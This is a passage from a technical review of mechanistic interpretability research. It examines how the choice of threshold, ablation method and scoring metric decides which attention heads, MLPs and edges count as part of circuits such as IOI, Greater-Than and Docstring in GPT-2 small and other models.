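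Faithfulness therefore does not justify including the 13 weaker heads, but they did make the circuit more complete. When the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the naive circuit did much worse than the model, while the 26-head circuit kept up with it. When they used the step-by-step search to find the worst removals they could, both circuits failed about equally badly.

Niels and Iván object that this kind of completeness test only removes components, when one would expect a test for missing parts to add them and check whether the circuit improves. They also note that the definition requires researchers to include every backup head, a design choice they think has arguments on both sides. Someone studying what the model does on normal inputs could reasonably leave out heads that only act after damage.

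### The MLPs

The clearest case of a spread-out contribution in IOI involves the model's twelve MLPs, which the circuit doesn't list. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only heads can move information between words. They left the MLPs running whenever they tested the circuit, so the 87% is the performance of 26 heads and all the MLPs together.

In an appendix, they report that removing the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the wrong name gets the higher logit. Removing any one of the other eleven has little effect, but removing all eleven together lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, about as much as removing the first alone.

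A threshold on individual effects could exclude all eleven later MLPs, although the model can't do the task without them. If the MLPs contributed equally and independently, removing any one would lower the model's logit difference by 0.42, or 12%. An effect of that size should have been noticeable in the single removals, so the MLPs may partly compensate for each other. Alternatively, replacing eleven layers with averages may damage the model more generally, because the later heads then receive input unlike anything they normally process. In that case, many other abilities might fail too. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work.

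### Greater-Than: a circuit built around MLPs

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found a circuit centred on MLPs in the same model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. The researchers added up the probabilities of all later years and subtracted those of all other years. A model that put 90% on later years and 10% on the rest would score 80%. GPT-2 small scores 81.7%.

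To find the circuit, they changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01 and passed the result along one route at a time. If a component normally favours years after 32, it now favours years after 01, and the score falls. They plotted the changes as heat maps, picked the components with the strongest colours, and then looked for what fed into them. They included a component if it changed performance "significantly", but did not give a numerical threshold.

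The researchers picked out MLPs 8 to 11 and one head, 9.1, from the first heat map. Working backwards through the MLPs, they added six heads that pass the starting year to MLP 8. These six also affect the output directly, though more weakly than the MLPs do. The researchers included these weak direct connections because the heads had already qualified.

MLP 8 would look minor to anyone who measured only its direct connection to the output. Corrupting that connection lowers performance by 14%, while corrupting MLP 8's routes through the later MLPs lowers it by 39%. The direct connection matters more for MLP 10, where corrupting it lowers performance by 56%, compared with 16% for the indirect route.

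The finished circuit of four MLPs and seven heads scores 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score. When the researchers corrupted the circuit and left everything else intact, the score dropped to −36.6%. The circuit also separates valid from invalid years slightly more sharply than the full model does, so some of the parts they left out apparently make the separation less sharp.

Hanna and colleagues then extended the circuit back to the input, which added MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer. They did not trace the queries, which help determine where a head attends. When they tested the extended circuit, the queries still received uncorrupted input from the whole model, so the score of 71.5% depends partly on components outside the circuit. Conmy and colleagues faced the same problem when they listed the circuit's edges. Every possible input to the queries would have made up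 more than half of the list, so they compromised and added only the early MLPs.

Even MLP 10, a strong member of this circuit, has 3,072 neurons, most of which can be corrupted with almost no effect. No single neuron can compute "greater than", because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of preferences for and against particular years. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the operation, and the top 100 or 200 produce a much clearer one. A cut-off applied to whole MLPs admits all 3,072 neurons, while one applied to individual neurons would have to divide them somewhere along this gradual improvement.

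Which components belong in the circuit also depends on the prompts. On the sequence "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", where YY stands for any two digits, the original circuit recovers 67.8% of the model's performance. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raises this to 90.3%. These three components fell below the researchers' informal cut-off on the first task but had a clear role in a closely related one.

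### Docstring: supporting heads and late additions

In the third analysis, *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs fills in a function's documentation. If the function's arguments include "state, size, shape" in that order and the documentation has already covered "state" and "size", the next entry should be "shape".

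The researchers changed different parts of the prompt and traced the effects from head to head. Four heads account for most of the circuit's performance, and two of these copy the answer to the output. The final list has eight heads, and the reasons for including the other four vary widely.

Head 0.5 mainly converts each word into a form that later heads use. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 supply information about order and position. Heimersheim and Janiak consider both essential, but neither shows up in the main experiments, because they carry the same information in the original and the altered prompts. An algorithm that ranked heads by those experiments would put them at the bottom.

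That leaves 1.2, which the researchers describe as giving additional support. It makes the two copying heads attend less to names that the documentation has already used. They put its effect there at only 0.12 in logit difference and count it among the components that help performance without being essential to the flow of information. But the model's average logit difference on this task is just 0.5, so 0.12 is almost a quarter of it. In the IOI circuit, some heads belong with effects of 1%. (In their summary of the Docstring circuit, Conmy and colleagues mention eight main heads but list only seven, without 1.2.)

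With all other heads ablated, the eight-head circuit chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for chance. That is 64% of the full model's improvement over chance. Adding head 1.0 raised accuracy to 48%, and then adding 0.1 and 2.3 raised it to 58%. Further heads brought only small gains, so the researchers stopped there.

They note that 1.0 and 2.3 seem to matter only once the model has been cut down to the circuit, so any ranking of heads in the intact model would have missed them. The circuit's final score of 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%, does not show that its eleven heads are the whole computation. Removing just two heads, 0.0 and 2.2, from the full model raises its accuracy to 72%. The circuit leaves out those two heads along with many weak helpers, and the effects roughly cancel out.

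Heimersheim and Janiak tested their choice of heads but not the connections between them. *Docstring official*, the documentation for a later re-implementation, points out that they ablated whole heads rather than the specific edges they had identified. The 58% therefore includes whatever the eleven heads do through connections that the explanation doesn't mention. Heimersheim and Janiak also report many other mechanisms that each improve performance by a small amount.

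### The case for stopping early

Wang and colleagues looked for a subgraph that is responsible for the task and understandable to people. By that standard, adding a component with no identifiable role makes a circuit more accurate but not more informative. Heimersheim and Janiak stopped adding heads when each new one brought little improvement. Hanna and colleagues presented their shorter circuit first because it already contained the MLPs that compare the years, which interested them most.

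A small circuit also allows researchers to test each role separately. To check that the Name Movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-Inhibition Heads, they separated two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. They set P to 1 if the position signal was correct and −1 if it was reversed, and T to 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal was correct, unrelated or reversed. The logit difference was then close to

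2.31 × P + 0.99 × T,

with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. Nobody has a comparable formula for the eight backup heads.

Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone was not the cause. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

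The main connections in the IOI circuit have since held up under a different method. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) traced contributions backwards through GPT-2 small without ablating anything in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. They checked three of the connections between classes of heads, and each appeared in at least 95% of their traces. Components in the first layer also received a lot of credit, but they did so even on prompts where no name was repeated, so they may only provide a constant background. A longer list based on contribution alone would include them, which is a good reason not to keep adding members just because they contribute something.

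Ease of understanding and importance are different criteria. In these three analyses, the parts with the clearest roles are mostly the strong ones, and the poorly understood parts include the fuzzy heads, half of the backup heads and nearly all the MLPs in IOI. Requiring a role that people can name therefore acts as a further cut-off, and it excludes some parts that matter. In the researchers' own tests, the later MLPs are indispensable as a group, and attention outside the 26 heads can make a difference of 3.09.

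A short explanation can also describe how to solve a task without describing how a particular model solves it. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a model with one layer and two heads, trained only on IOI, solves it perfectly. GPT-2 small learned the task while learning to predict all kinds of text, and its solution may be far less compact.

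The experiment with the extra sentence supports the same conclusion. When both names appear twice, removing every repeated name leaves no answer, so a model that relied entirely on this procedure would do no better than chance. GPT-2 small still gave the right name the higher logit about 77% of the time, with an average logit difference of 1.23. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the model handles these sentences.

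## What happens to known circuits when the threshold is moved

Unlike analysis by hand, which ends with one circuit, an automated search gives a different circuit for each threshold. Researchers can therefore lower the threshold, see which members are added and compare the result with the circuit found by hand. Conmy and colleagues did this with ACDC for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring.

### IOI: nine heads, then many more

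Conmy and colleagues ran the IOI search on 50 prompts, all from one sentence template. The strict run, with τ = 0.0575, returned nine of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads and no others. Conmy and colleagues consider these nine sufficient for the task. The nine include Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads but neither of the Negative Name Movers. The paper's appendix counts Previous Token Heads among the nine in one passage but lists them as missing in another.

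The looser run used a τ of 0.00398, about 14 times lower, and produced the 443-edge circuit that includes heads 9.2 and 11.11. This circuit also had Previous Token Heads, both Negative Name Movers, and many other heads that Wang and colleagues had not described.

The two runs also differed in how they defined edges. The strict run used a single edge for each connection between two heads, while the loose run used separate edges for the query, key and value inputs. Deleting a combined edge cuts three connections at once and will usually do more damage, so a threshold of 0.0575 is less strict with combined edges than it would be with separate ones.

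It is surprising that the Negative Name Movers appear so late, because one of them, 10.7, had a larger effect than Name Mover 9.9 in Wang and colleagues' minimality test. They may appear late because ACDC removes a negative head whenever doing so offsets its earlier deletions of helpful parts.

Even at the looser threshold, ACDC found only 443 edges, while the hand-found circuit has 1,041 in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction. Some of the 443 are outside the hand-found circuit because they involve the undocumented heads, so ACDC recovered less than 43% of the hand-found edges.

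### Greater-Than and Docstring

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges at τ = 0.01585. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and together they covered all five of its component types. This is strong agreement, since 68 edges chosen at random would on average include fewer than one from that circuit. But the circuit as reconstructed has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

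The docstring circuit allows a closer comparison because Conmy and colleagues measured how well several versions of it performed. They reconstructed the edges that Heimersheim and Janiak described but could not test separately. They also tested the eight heads found by hand, with all the connections between them.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
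| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-found edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Eight hand-found heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC optimising logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The strict ACDC circuit and the hand-found edges are almost the same size, share most of their heads and perform almost equally, but both fail at the task. Their logit differences are clearly negative, which means that on average a wrong argument name gets a higher logit than the correct one. Lowering the threshold to τ = 0.005 adds 224 edges that were below the strict cut-off. With them, the circuit can do the task, and its logit difference rises from −1.7 to 0.58, slightly above the full model's.

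More edges do not guarantee a better circuit. The 98-edge circuit does better on both measures than the eight heads with their 464 connections. Many of those 464 must be useless or harmful for the task, and some useful connections must lead to heads outside the eight.

Head 1.2, which Heimersheim and Janiak called a supporting head, is absent from the 34-edge circuit but present in the 98-edge and 258-edge circuits. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 are also absent from the 34-edge circuit, for the same reason they did not show up in the main experiments of the hand analysis.

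Even with the strict threshold, the circuit includes head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak added late and which seems to matter only when other parts of the model have been removed. ACDC tests each edge in a model with some parts already removed, which may be why it found the head. Conmy and colleagues could also see where head 1.0 connects to the rest of the circuit, which was unclear from the hand analysis.

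### Scoring a whole sweep against an answer key

Conmy and colleagues used ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curves to compare search methods without settling on one threshold. They treated the hand-found circuit as the correct answer, ran each method at many thresholds and calculated two rates for every resulting circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that the resulting circuit contains, and the false-positive rate is the share of the model's other edges that it contains. Both rates are near zero at a strict threshold and rise as it loosens. The area under the curve is 1 if some threshold recovers the hand-found circuit exactly, and about 0.5 if the method does no better than chance.

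When ACDC optimised KL divergence, its area was 0.87 for IOI, 0.85 for Greater-Than and 0.98 for Docstring, higher than the areas for the two older methods in the comparison. When it optimised each task's own performance measure instead, the area hardly changed for Docstring but fell to 0.59 for IOI and 0.46 for Greater-Than.

The 68 edges on Greater-Than come from a run that optimised the task's own measure. A sweep that scored slightly below chance overall therefore included a threshold with no false positives. The area under the curve is low partly because Conmy and colleagues draw the curve between two tested thresholds by assuming the worst case, in which all the wrong edges enter before any of the right ones. Widely spaced points therefore reduce the area.

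The area under the curve can also be large when a circuit includes many extra edges. GPT-2 small has 32,661 edges outside the Greater-Than key, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about 327 wrong edges. A circuit with this rate that contained the whole key would have 589 edges, more than half of them wrong, yet its point on the graph would be very close to the ideal corner. Most of the points on the curves come from larger circuits, with more than 10% of the model's edges, and Conmy and colleagues themselves don't expect circuits of that size to be very important.

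A more basic problem is that the answer key may be wrong. Conmy and colleagues concede that hand-found circuits probably include some extraneous edges and miss more important ones. For IOI, Wang and colleagues described connections between classes of heads, which the key turns into edges by connecting every member of one class to every member of the next. The key also includes all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, whose role Wang and colleagues had not studied. A search's true-positive rate falls when it correctly drops a useless edge that is in the key, and its false-positive rate rises when it correctly finds an edge that the key omits. The area under the curve therefore measures how closely the search agrees with the earlier researchers, even where they were mistaken.

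Miller and colleagues note that comparing a recovered circuit with a known one can mislead if the known circuit was identified with a different ablation method. This applies to IOI, where Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by mean-ablating whole heads, while ACDC resamples individual edges.

### Superfluous or overlooked?

Conmy and colleagues describe the undocumented heads in the looser IOI circuit as extraneous, and there are good reasons to doubt that they belong. With only 50 prompts from one template, a head could pass the threshold because of a chance pattern in the names or a peculiarity of the sentence. Some may also have remained because of the order of deletion.

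With KL divergence, an edge can also pass the threshold because it changes the probability of "the" or "him" without affecting the choice between the two names. Such an edge would contribute to the model's output on these sentences, but calling it part of the IOI mechanism would be misleading.

Conmy and colleagues also tested whether search methods find circuits where none should exist. They scrambled the weights of a small trained model, which destroyed its ability to continue repeated sequences, and then searched the scrambled model for a subgraph that reproduced the original behaviour. A reliable method should not find one. The two older methods had some success, mainly with zero ablation, which suggests that they are more likely than ACDC to report circuits that aren't there. This gives some support to ACDC's circuits as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular weak head belongs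 in them.

Other evidence suggests that the hand analysis overlooked real members. Wang and colleagues' completeness tests pointed to important attention outside their circuit. In Docstring, for example, researchers at first left out head 1.0, a useful head that an automated search ranked highly.

The undocumented heads 9.2 and 11.11 appeared in the same run as the Negative Name Movers, which include 10.7. No threshold that Conmy and colleagues report recovers the negative heads without the undocumented ones. Accepting 10.7 and rejecting 9.2 therefore requires a reason other than the cut-off, and in practice the reason is that somebody has worked out what 10.7 does. Researchers could test the undocumented heads on new prompts from several templates and measure their effect on the two names separately from their effect on other words. Until then, the heads' presence in the circuit is a reason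 to investigate them, even though their absence from the hand-found list is weak evidence that they don't matter.

### Overlap and faithfulness

If the hand-found circuit is an unreliable reference, researchers can instead test whether a circuit does the task. The two standards can give very different results. Hanna and colleagues, who introduced the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching, used the plain version to find the smallest IOI circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's nodes. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, and the corresponding Greater-Than circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

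A few missing edges can cause such a failure. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP. At around 250 edges, its circuit performed much worse than the integrated-gradients circuit, even though it overlapped more with a circuit built from exact ablation scores. An overlap score counts all edges equally, although almost everything downstream depends on this one.

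Overlap between circuits for different tasks has a similar weakness. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a given capital with one for naming a thing's category, such as gems for diamonds. The number of nodes the circuits shared, divided by the number in either circuit, was 0.58. The category circuit, which is much larger, reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit also did moderately well on agreement and on a gender-bias task. A large circuit can apparently be faithful on tasks it wasn't selected for, so high faithfulness doesn't prove that all its members are specific to the task.

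A circuit can also be faithful when its top-ranked components differ from the canonical ones. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used their software library CircuitKIT to run six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. They compared each method's 15 top-ranked components with a list of 15 canonical IOI heads. Circuits from three gradient-based methods, including both versions of attribution patching, reproduced the model's full performance when the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones. Each of these methods found nine or ten of the canonical heads, an overlap of only 0.43 to 0.50 when measured as the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either list.

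A fourth method, contextual decomposition, splits each activation into a part relevant to the chosen source and a part that isn't, and follows both through the model. Its circuit reached 89% in the same test and 100% when the researchers replaced everything outside it with zeros. Its top 15 components were twelve MLPs and three heads, none of them canonical. Because the canonical list contains only heads, a method scored against it gets no credit for finding MLPs, although Wang and colleagues had shown that GPT-2 small can't do IOI without its MLPs.

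The overlap was measured on the top 15 components, but the faithfulness scores belong to much larger circuits, so these results don't show that two entirely different groups of 15 can each do the task. At the sparsity setting Seth and colleagues used, their circuits keep about 70% of a model's components (371 of 528 in one Llama model). Two circuits that large can share most of their components and still rank different ones highest. The canonical list also has a cut-off, since it includes only 15 of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads.

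### Larger circuits with the same performance

Circuits of different sizes can also perform equally well. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, compared path patching with pruning, a family of methods that remove parts of a network to reduce the computation it needs. They automated path patching with a statistical cut-off, including a head if the size of its effect exceeded the average by a set number of standard deviations, between 1 and 2.5. For each of five tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest resulting circuit that restored at least 75% of the model's logit difference, or the best one if none did. They then looked for the smallest pruned model with the same performance.

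The ordinary pruning method ranks heads by the size of their weights and activations, so it does not distinguish heads that serve the task from heads that are active on any text. On average it had to keep 55% of the model's heads, or about 79. A modified version, which ranks heads by how their activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts, kept about 46. For predicting gendered pronouns, the ordinary version kept 87 heads and the modified one 38, and the smaller circuit performed slightly better. Both versions retained about 86% of the path-patching heads on average, so most of the difference in size comes from heads outside that set.

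The path-patching circuits were always smaller, by at least 48% compared with ordinary pruning and at least 4% compared with modified pruning. That 4% was one head in a circuit of 24. The pruning searches changed the share of removed heads in steps of ten percentage points, or about 14 heads, so a difference of one head means little.

Since the larger circuits did no better, many of their extra heads are probably unnecessary, at least for the logit difference. The Docstring task was an exception to the pattern of overlap, as the modified pruning method missed more of the path-patching heads there, but its circuit performed better than the path-patching one. Andersen and colleagues conclude that the path-patching circuit may not be a unique standard for the others to match.

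### How size grows with the faithfulness target

The size of a circuit also depends on how much of the model's performance it has to reproduce. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this in several fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small. The two models in the main pair started from the same weights and were fine-tuned on the same text. One was trained normally, while the other, the robust model, was also trained to handle small input changes that an attack had chosen to cause errors. Both chose the right name in more than 99% of IOI prompts. Elimadi ranked the edges by integrated-gradients attribution and kept the top 512, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, until the circuit reached each performance target. A second pair was fine-tuned on a different text.

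| Model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, first text | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust, first text | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard, second text | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Robust, second text | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the first standard model, reaching 70% takes 512 of the 32,491 edges, and reaching 95% takes 16,000, or almost half the model. Each number is the first tested size that met the target, so the true requirement at 95% lies somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000. A researcher who stopped at 85% would report a circuit with about 3% of the model's edges and might reasonably call the computation sparse. Going from 85% to 95% takes at least 7,000 more edges.

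The comparison between models also changes with the target. In the first pair, the standard model needs fewer edges at 70%, the two are level at 80% and 85%, and the robust model needs far fewer at 90% and 95%. The standard model's advantage at 70% is weak evidence, since Elimadi considers subgraphs below 85% too unfaithful to count as circuits, and in the second pair the robust model needs fewer edges at 70%. The robust model's advantage at high targets is better supported, because it appeared in all six adversarially trained versions on the first text and again on the second.

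These percentages are not directly comparable with the 87% for the hand-found IOI circuit. Elimadi corrupts a prompt by swapping the two names, so the name that was wrong becomes the right one. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A circuit with no preference between the names then has a logit difference of 0 and a faithfulness of 50%. At 70% faithfulness its logit difference is 1.6, or 40% of the model's, and at 95% it is 3.6, or 90%. The last part of the curve therefore covers a range that many researchers would consider ordinary faithfulness.

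The thousands of extra edges may not all be needed, because the counts depend on how the edges are ranked. If attribution scores place an important edge at rank 7,000, the circuit has to include thousands of less useful edges before reaching it. In the original GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built from exact ablation scores quickly exceeded 80% faithfulness on IOI, while those built from gradient estimates based on the logit difference levelled off at about 60%. Elimadi's sizes are therefore upper limits on the smallest circuit that would meet each target.

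### The ablation method moves the line too

A faithfulness target of 85% seems to fix the standard, but the same circuit can pass or fail depending on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with the hand-found IOI circuit. They kept its membership fixed and varied three choices in the test:

- **Nodes or edges.** Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads outside the circuit. Ablating every edge outside it instead gave substantially higher scores. Edge ablation also cuts unlisted connections between the circuit's own heads, so some of those connections may work against the right answer.
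- **Mean or resampled values.** Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- **Token positions.** Wang and colleagues assigned each head to particular positions in the sentence and ablated it elsewhere. When Miller and colleagues ignored these positions and left each circuit component intact throughout the sentence, the scores were consistently lower.

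The version with edges and specific positions is closest to the mechanism Wang and colleagues claimed, and its median score was well over 100%. Conmy and colleagues resampled edges without separating positions and measured a logit difference of 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the model, or 79%. Their prompts also came from only one template, so the ablation method may not explain the whole difference from the original 87%. Still, a search with an 85% target would have stopped before reaching this circuit under one test and continued past it under another. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues might have included different edges if they had used a different test.

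On Docstring, the ablation method changes which edges belong to the circuit. With τ = 0.067 and logit difference as the measure, ACDC kept 98 edges when Conmy and colleagues used corrupted activations and 177 when they used zeros. The larger circuit also performed much worse, with a logit difference of about −2.9 instead of 0.32. The same threshold therefore does not set the same standard under different ablation methods.

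Methods that score the same under one kind of ablation can score differently under another. The three circuits that Seth and colleagues found for IOI with gradient-based methods all scored 100% when corrupted activations replaced everything outside the circuit. When zeros were used instead, they scored 88%, 70% and 22%. The circuit that scored 22% contained ten of the 15 canonical heads, and the other two contained nine each.

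The way researchers average results can determine whether a circuit meets a target score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order produced substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. The scores also increased with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations and were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

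The average hides large differences between prompts. In some of Miller and colleagues' tests, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so on many prompts the 26-head circuit does noticeably better or worse than the model. A component that looks negligible on average may therefore matter a good deal on some prompts. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model barely prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

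## How long the weak tail is when every component is scored

Circuit searches score a model's parts to decide which to keep. The scores of the discarded parts show how many weak contributions there are and how large they are relative to the strong ones. Several recent studies examine the full set of scores, but their totals are not directly comparable because they count different units, from single neurons to entire attention layers.

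### How much of the graph a prediction needs

*Sparse or Dense?* estimates how much of the network each prediction uses in 13 language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. It treats every token separately, so its edges are finer than connections between whole components. An attention head has one edge for each token it reads from, and that edge carries the vector the head moves from that token to the current one. In a layer with 32 heads, the last token of a 20-token text receives 640 such edges. Other edges carry the MLP's output and the residual stream.

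The method works backwards from the final output and keeps each edge whose vector is large enough, measured by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It sets the other edges to zero. The researchers call the remaining subgraph a trace. A trace's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between its next-token probabilities and the full model's. If there were only two possible tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the trace gave them 0.5 each, the error would be 0.3.

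The researchers applied 15 thresholds to each of 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia and plotted the error against the share of edges kept. Computation density is the area under that curve. The density would be 0.5 if the error fell in a straight line from 1 with no edges to 0 with all of them, and 0.05 if it fell to 0, also in a straight line, with only a tenth of the edges.

In all 13 models, the average error fell roughly in a straight line as traces grew, with no point where a small trace suddenly became good enough. In OLMo 2 7B, traces with about 30% of the edges could recover the most likely next token but not the rest of the distribution. Density also varied widely between passages. It was 0.5 for one about a critic's dislike of some music and 0.8 for one about the history of mathematics in social analysis, which needed almost the whole graph. Passages that were dense in one model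 tended to be dense in the others (average rank correlation 0.48), so the variation comes partly from the text.

These densities depend on how well the method chooses edges. The traces did better than random connected subgraphs of the same size. But a large vector may not have a large effect on the output, because later layers may not use it or another vector may cancel it. The researchers acknowledge that a better method could give lower densities, and that replacing edges with averages instead of zeros might be more accurate.

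They also warn that high density may reflect redundancy, in which case a sparse circuit could be one of several routes to the same answer. If one short route reproduced the model's full output distribution, an ideal search would find it and report a low density. A search that ranks edges by size could instead select parts of several routes without completing any. The straight-line decline is therefore good evidence that large vectors are spread widely through these models, but weaker evidence that a prediction needs all of them.

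### The choice of denominator

Researchers often summarise a list of scores by counting how many components account for 90% of the total. When some components work against the answer, the count depends heavily on how they calculate that total.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and scored 46,080 components: its 36,864 MLP neurons and 9,216 attention channels. An attention channel is one of the 64 numbers that each head produces before writing to the residual stream. A component's score is its activation multiplied by how strongly the direction it writes in favours the predicted token. Scores can be positive or negative, and they add up exactly to these components' net contribution to that token's logit.

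Suppose four components each contribute 1.0 to a logit, a thousand weak ones contribute 0.02 each, and another thousand contribute −0.02 each. The weak components cancel, so the net contribution is 4.0. The table shows how many components it takes to reach 90% of three totals, alongside Oskin's median counts for 115 predictions.

| Total | Value in the example | Components for 90% in the example | Components for 90% in Oskin's model |
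|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum | 4 | 4 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 24 | 884 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 44 | 1,784 | 23,971 |

All three counts are correct. The net count gives the smallest number of contributions that add up to nearly the whole result. The absolute count shows how many components are involved in raising or lowering it. In the example, removing all 2,000 weak components would leave the logit at 4.0, but removing only the thousand that help would lower it to −16, a far larger effect than that of the four strong components.

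The net count can also hide how much the components further down the ranking contribute. In the example, adding components from the top of the list takes the sum past 4.0 and up to 24 before the negative contributions bring it back down. In Oskin's model, the opposing contributions typically add up to about 20 times the net, so the helpful ones must add up to about 21 times. The 53 components therefore supply only about 4% of the total push towards the predicted token.

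Oskin argues that the net is the right total because most of the cancelling activity carries information from layer to layer, which a network has to do whatever it is about to predict. A fixed linear map of a layer's input accounted for 74% of what the layer added to the residual stream. Replacing one layer's output with the map's estimate left the predicted token unchanged in a median of 92% of cases. Oskin also looked for components that specifically suppress the runner-up token and found none.

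Removal experiments also support the signed ranking. Removing the 128 components with the highest signed scores changed nearly every prediction, while removing random ones changed at most 5%. Ranking by absolute value worked less well because it also selected components with large negative scores, whose removal can raise the predicted token's logit. Still, the logit fell by only 42–50% of what the scores implied, because the remaining components made up for part of the loss.

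The scores also measure only what a component writes directly to the output, so a component that affects the output only through later components scores zero. When Oskin traced the inputs of the high-scoring components back through the network, the total came to between 1% and 3% of the model, or several hundred to over a thousand components.

The result also depends on the unit being counted. Counting whole heads instead of channels in the same model reduced the 53 components to 24 and raised attention's apparent share of the prediction from 27% to 45%, because every channel of a head now counted as part of one component.

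### Fewer components than the ranking suggests

Oskin also searched for small sets of neurons and channels that could produce the predicted token on their own. At the last position in the text, the search kept only the chosen set and set all other neurons and channels to zero, while earlier positions ran normally. A median of eight components was enough. The eight with the highest scores reproduced the token in only 7% of cases, and eight random ones never did.

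The highest-scoring components may lack the inputs they need, as can the top-ranked edges in an automated search. A ranking can therefore make a computation look more spread out than it has to be, which is a reason to treat the densities in *Sparse or Dense?* as upper estimates. The two experiments also set different standards. Oskin required only that the most likely token stay the same and disturbed only one position, while the density measure covers the whole distribution and removes edges throughout the text.

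The eight components were often not the only ones that worked. When Oskin started the search from random components instead of high-scoring ones, the new set shared no members with the original in about a fifth of cases. This fits the warning about redundant routes, and it means a successful set of eight cannot be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

### Scores with no gap

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 choices between a short-term and a long-term course of action. They used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of individual attention heads and MLP neurons, and found no gap dividing the scores into two groups. Such a gap would have made a cut-off less arbitrary.

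Most scores were close to zero, and even the highest-scoring component accounted for less than 1% of the total. The distribution followed neither a power law nor an exponential. Under a power law, the number of components above a given score falls by a constant factor each time the score doubles, while under an exponential it does so each time the score rises by a fixed amount. A good fit to either curve would have let the researchers describe the tail with one or two numbers and estimate how much of the total lay beyond any cut-off they chose. It still wouldn't have provided a cut-off, because both curves are smooth.

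Rios-Sialer and colleagues found little theoretical justification for choosing any particular number of components. They used the ranking only to narrow the search and looked at where the high scores were concentrated, which was more stable than the list of individual components. Whichever cut-off they used, the high-scoring components were mostly in layers 21 to 35, with a peak at layer 24.

A second experiment on the same model gave a much shorter list. The researchers replaced the output of entire attention or MLP layers, using 71 pairs of prompts that stated a time horizon explicitly. Attention layers 24 and 21 and MLP layers 35 and 31 had the largest effects. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe these four as clearly separate from the rest, but the fifth-ranked component still had about half the effect of the first, so the gap after the fourth can't be very wide.

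Grouping could explain much of the difference. If a layer's 32 heads each contributed 0.01 in the same direction, none would stand out, but the layer would contribute 0.32. The two experiments also used different prompts, and one estimated effects from gradients while the other measured them, so comparing the experiments does not isolate the effect of grouping. The researchers leave open whether the long tail in the first experiment comes from the model or from the method.

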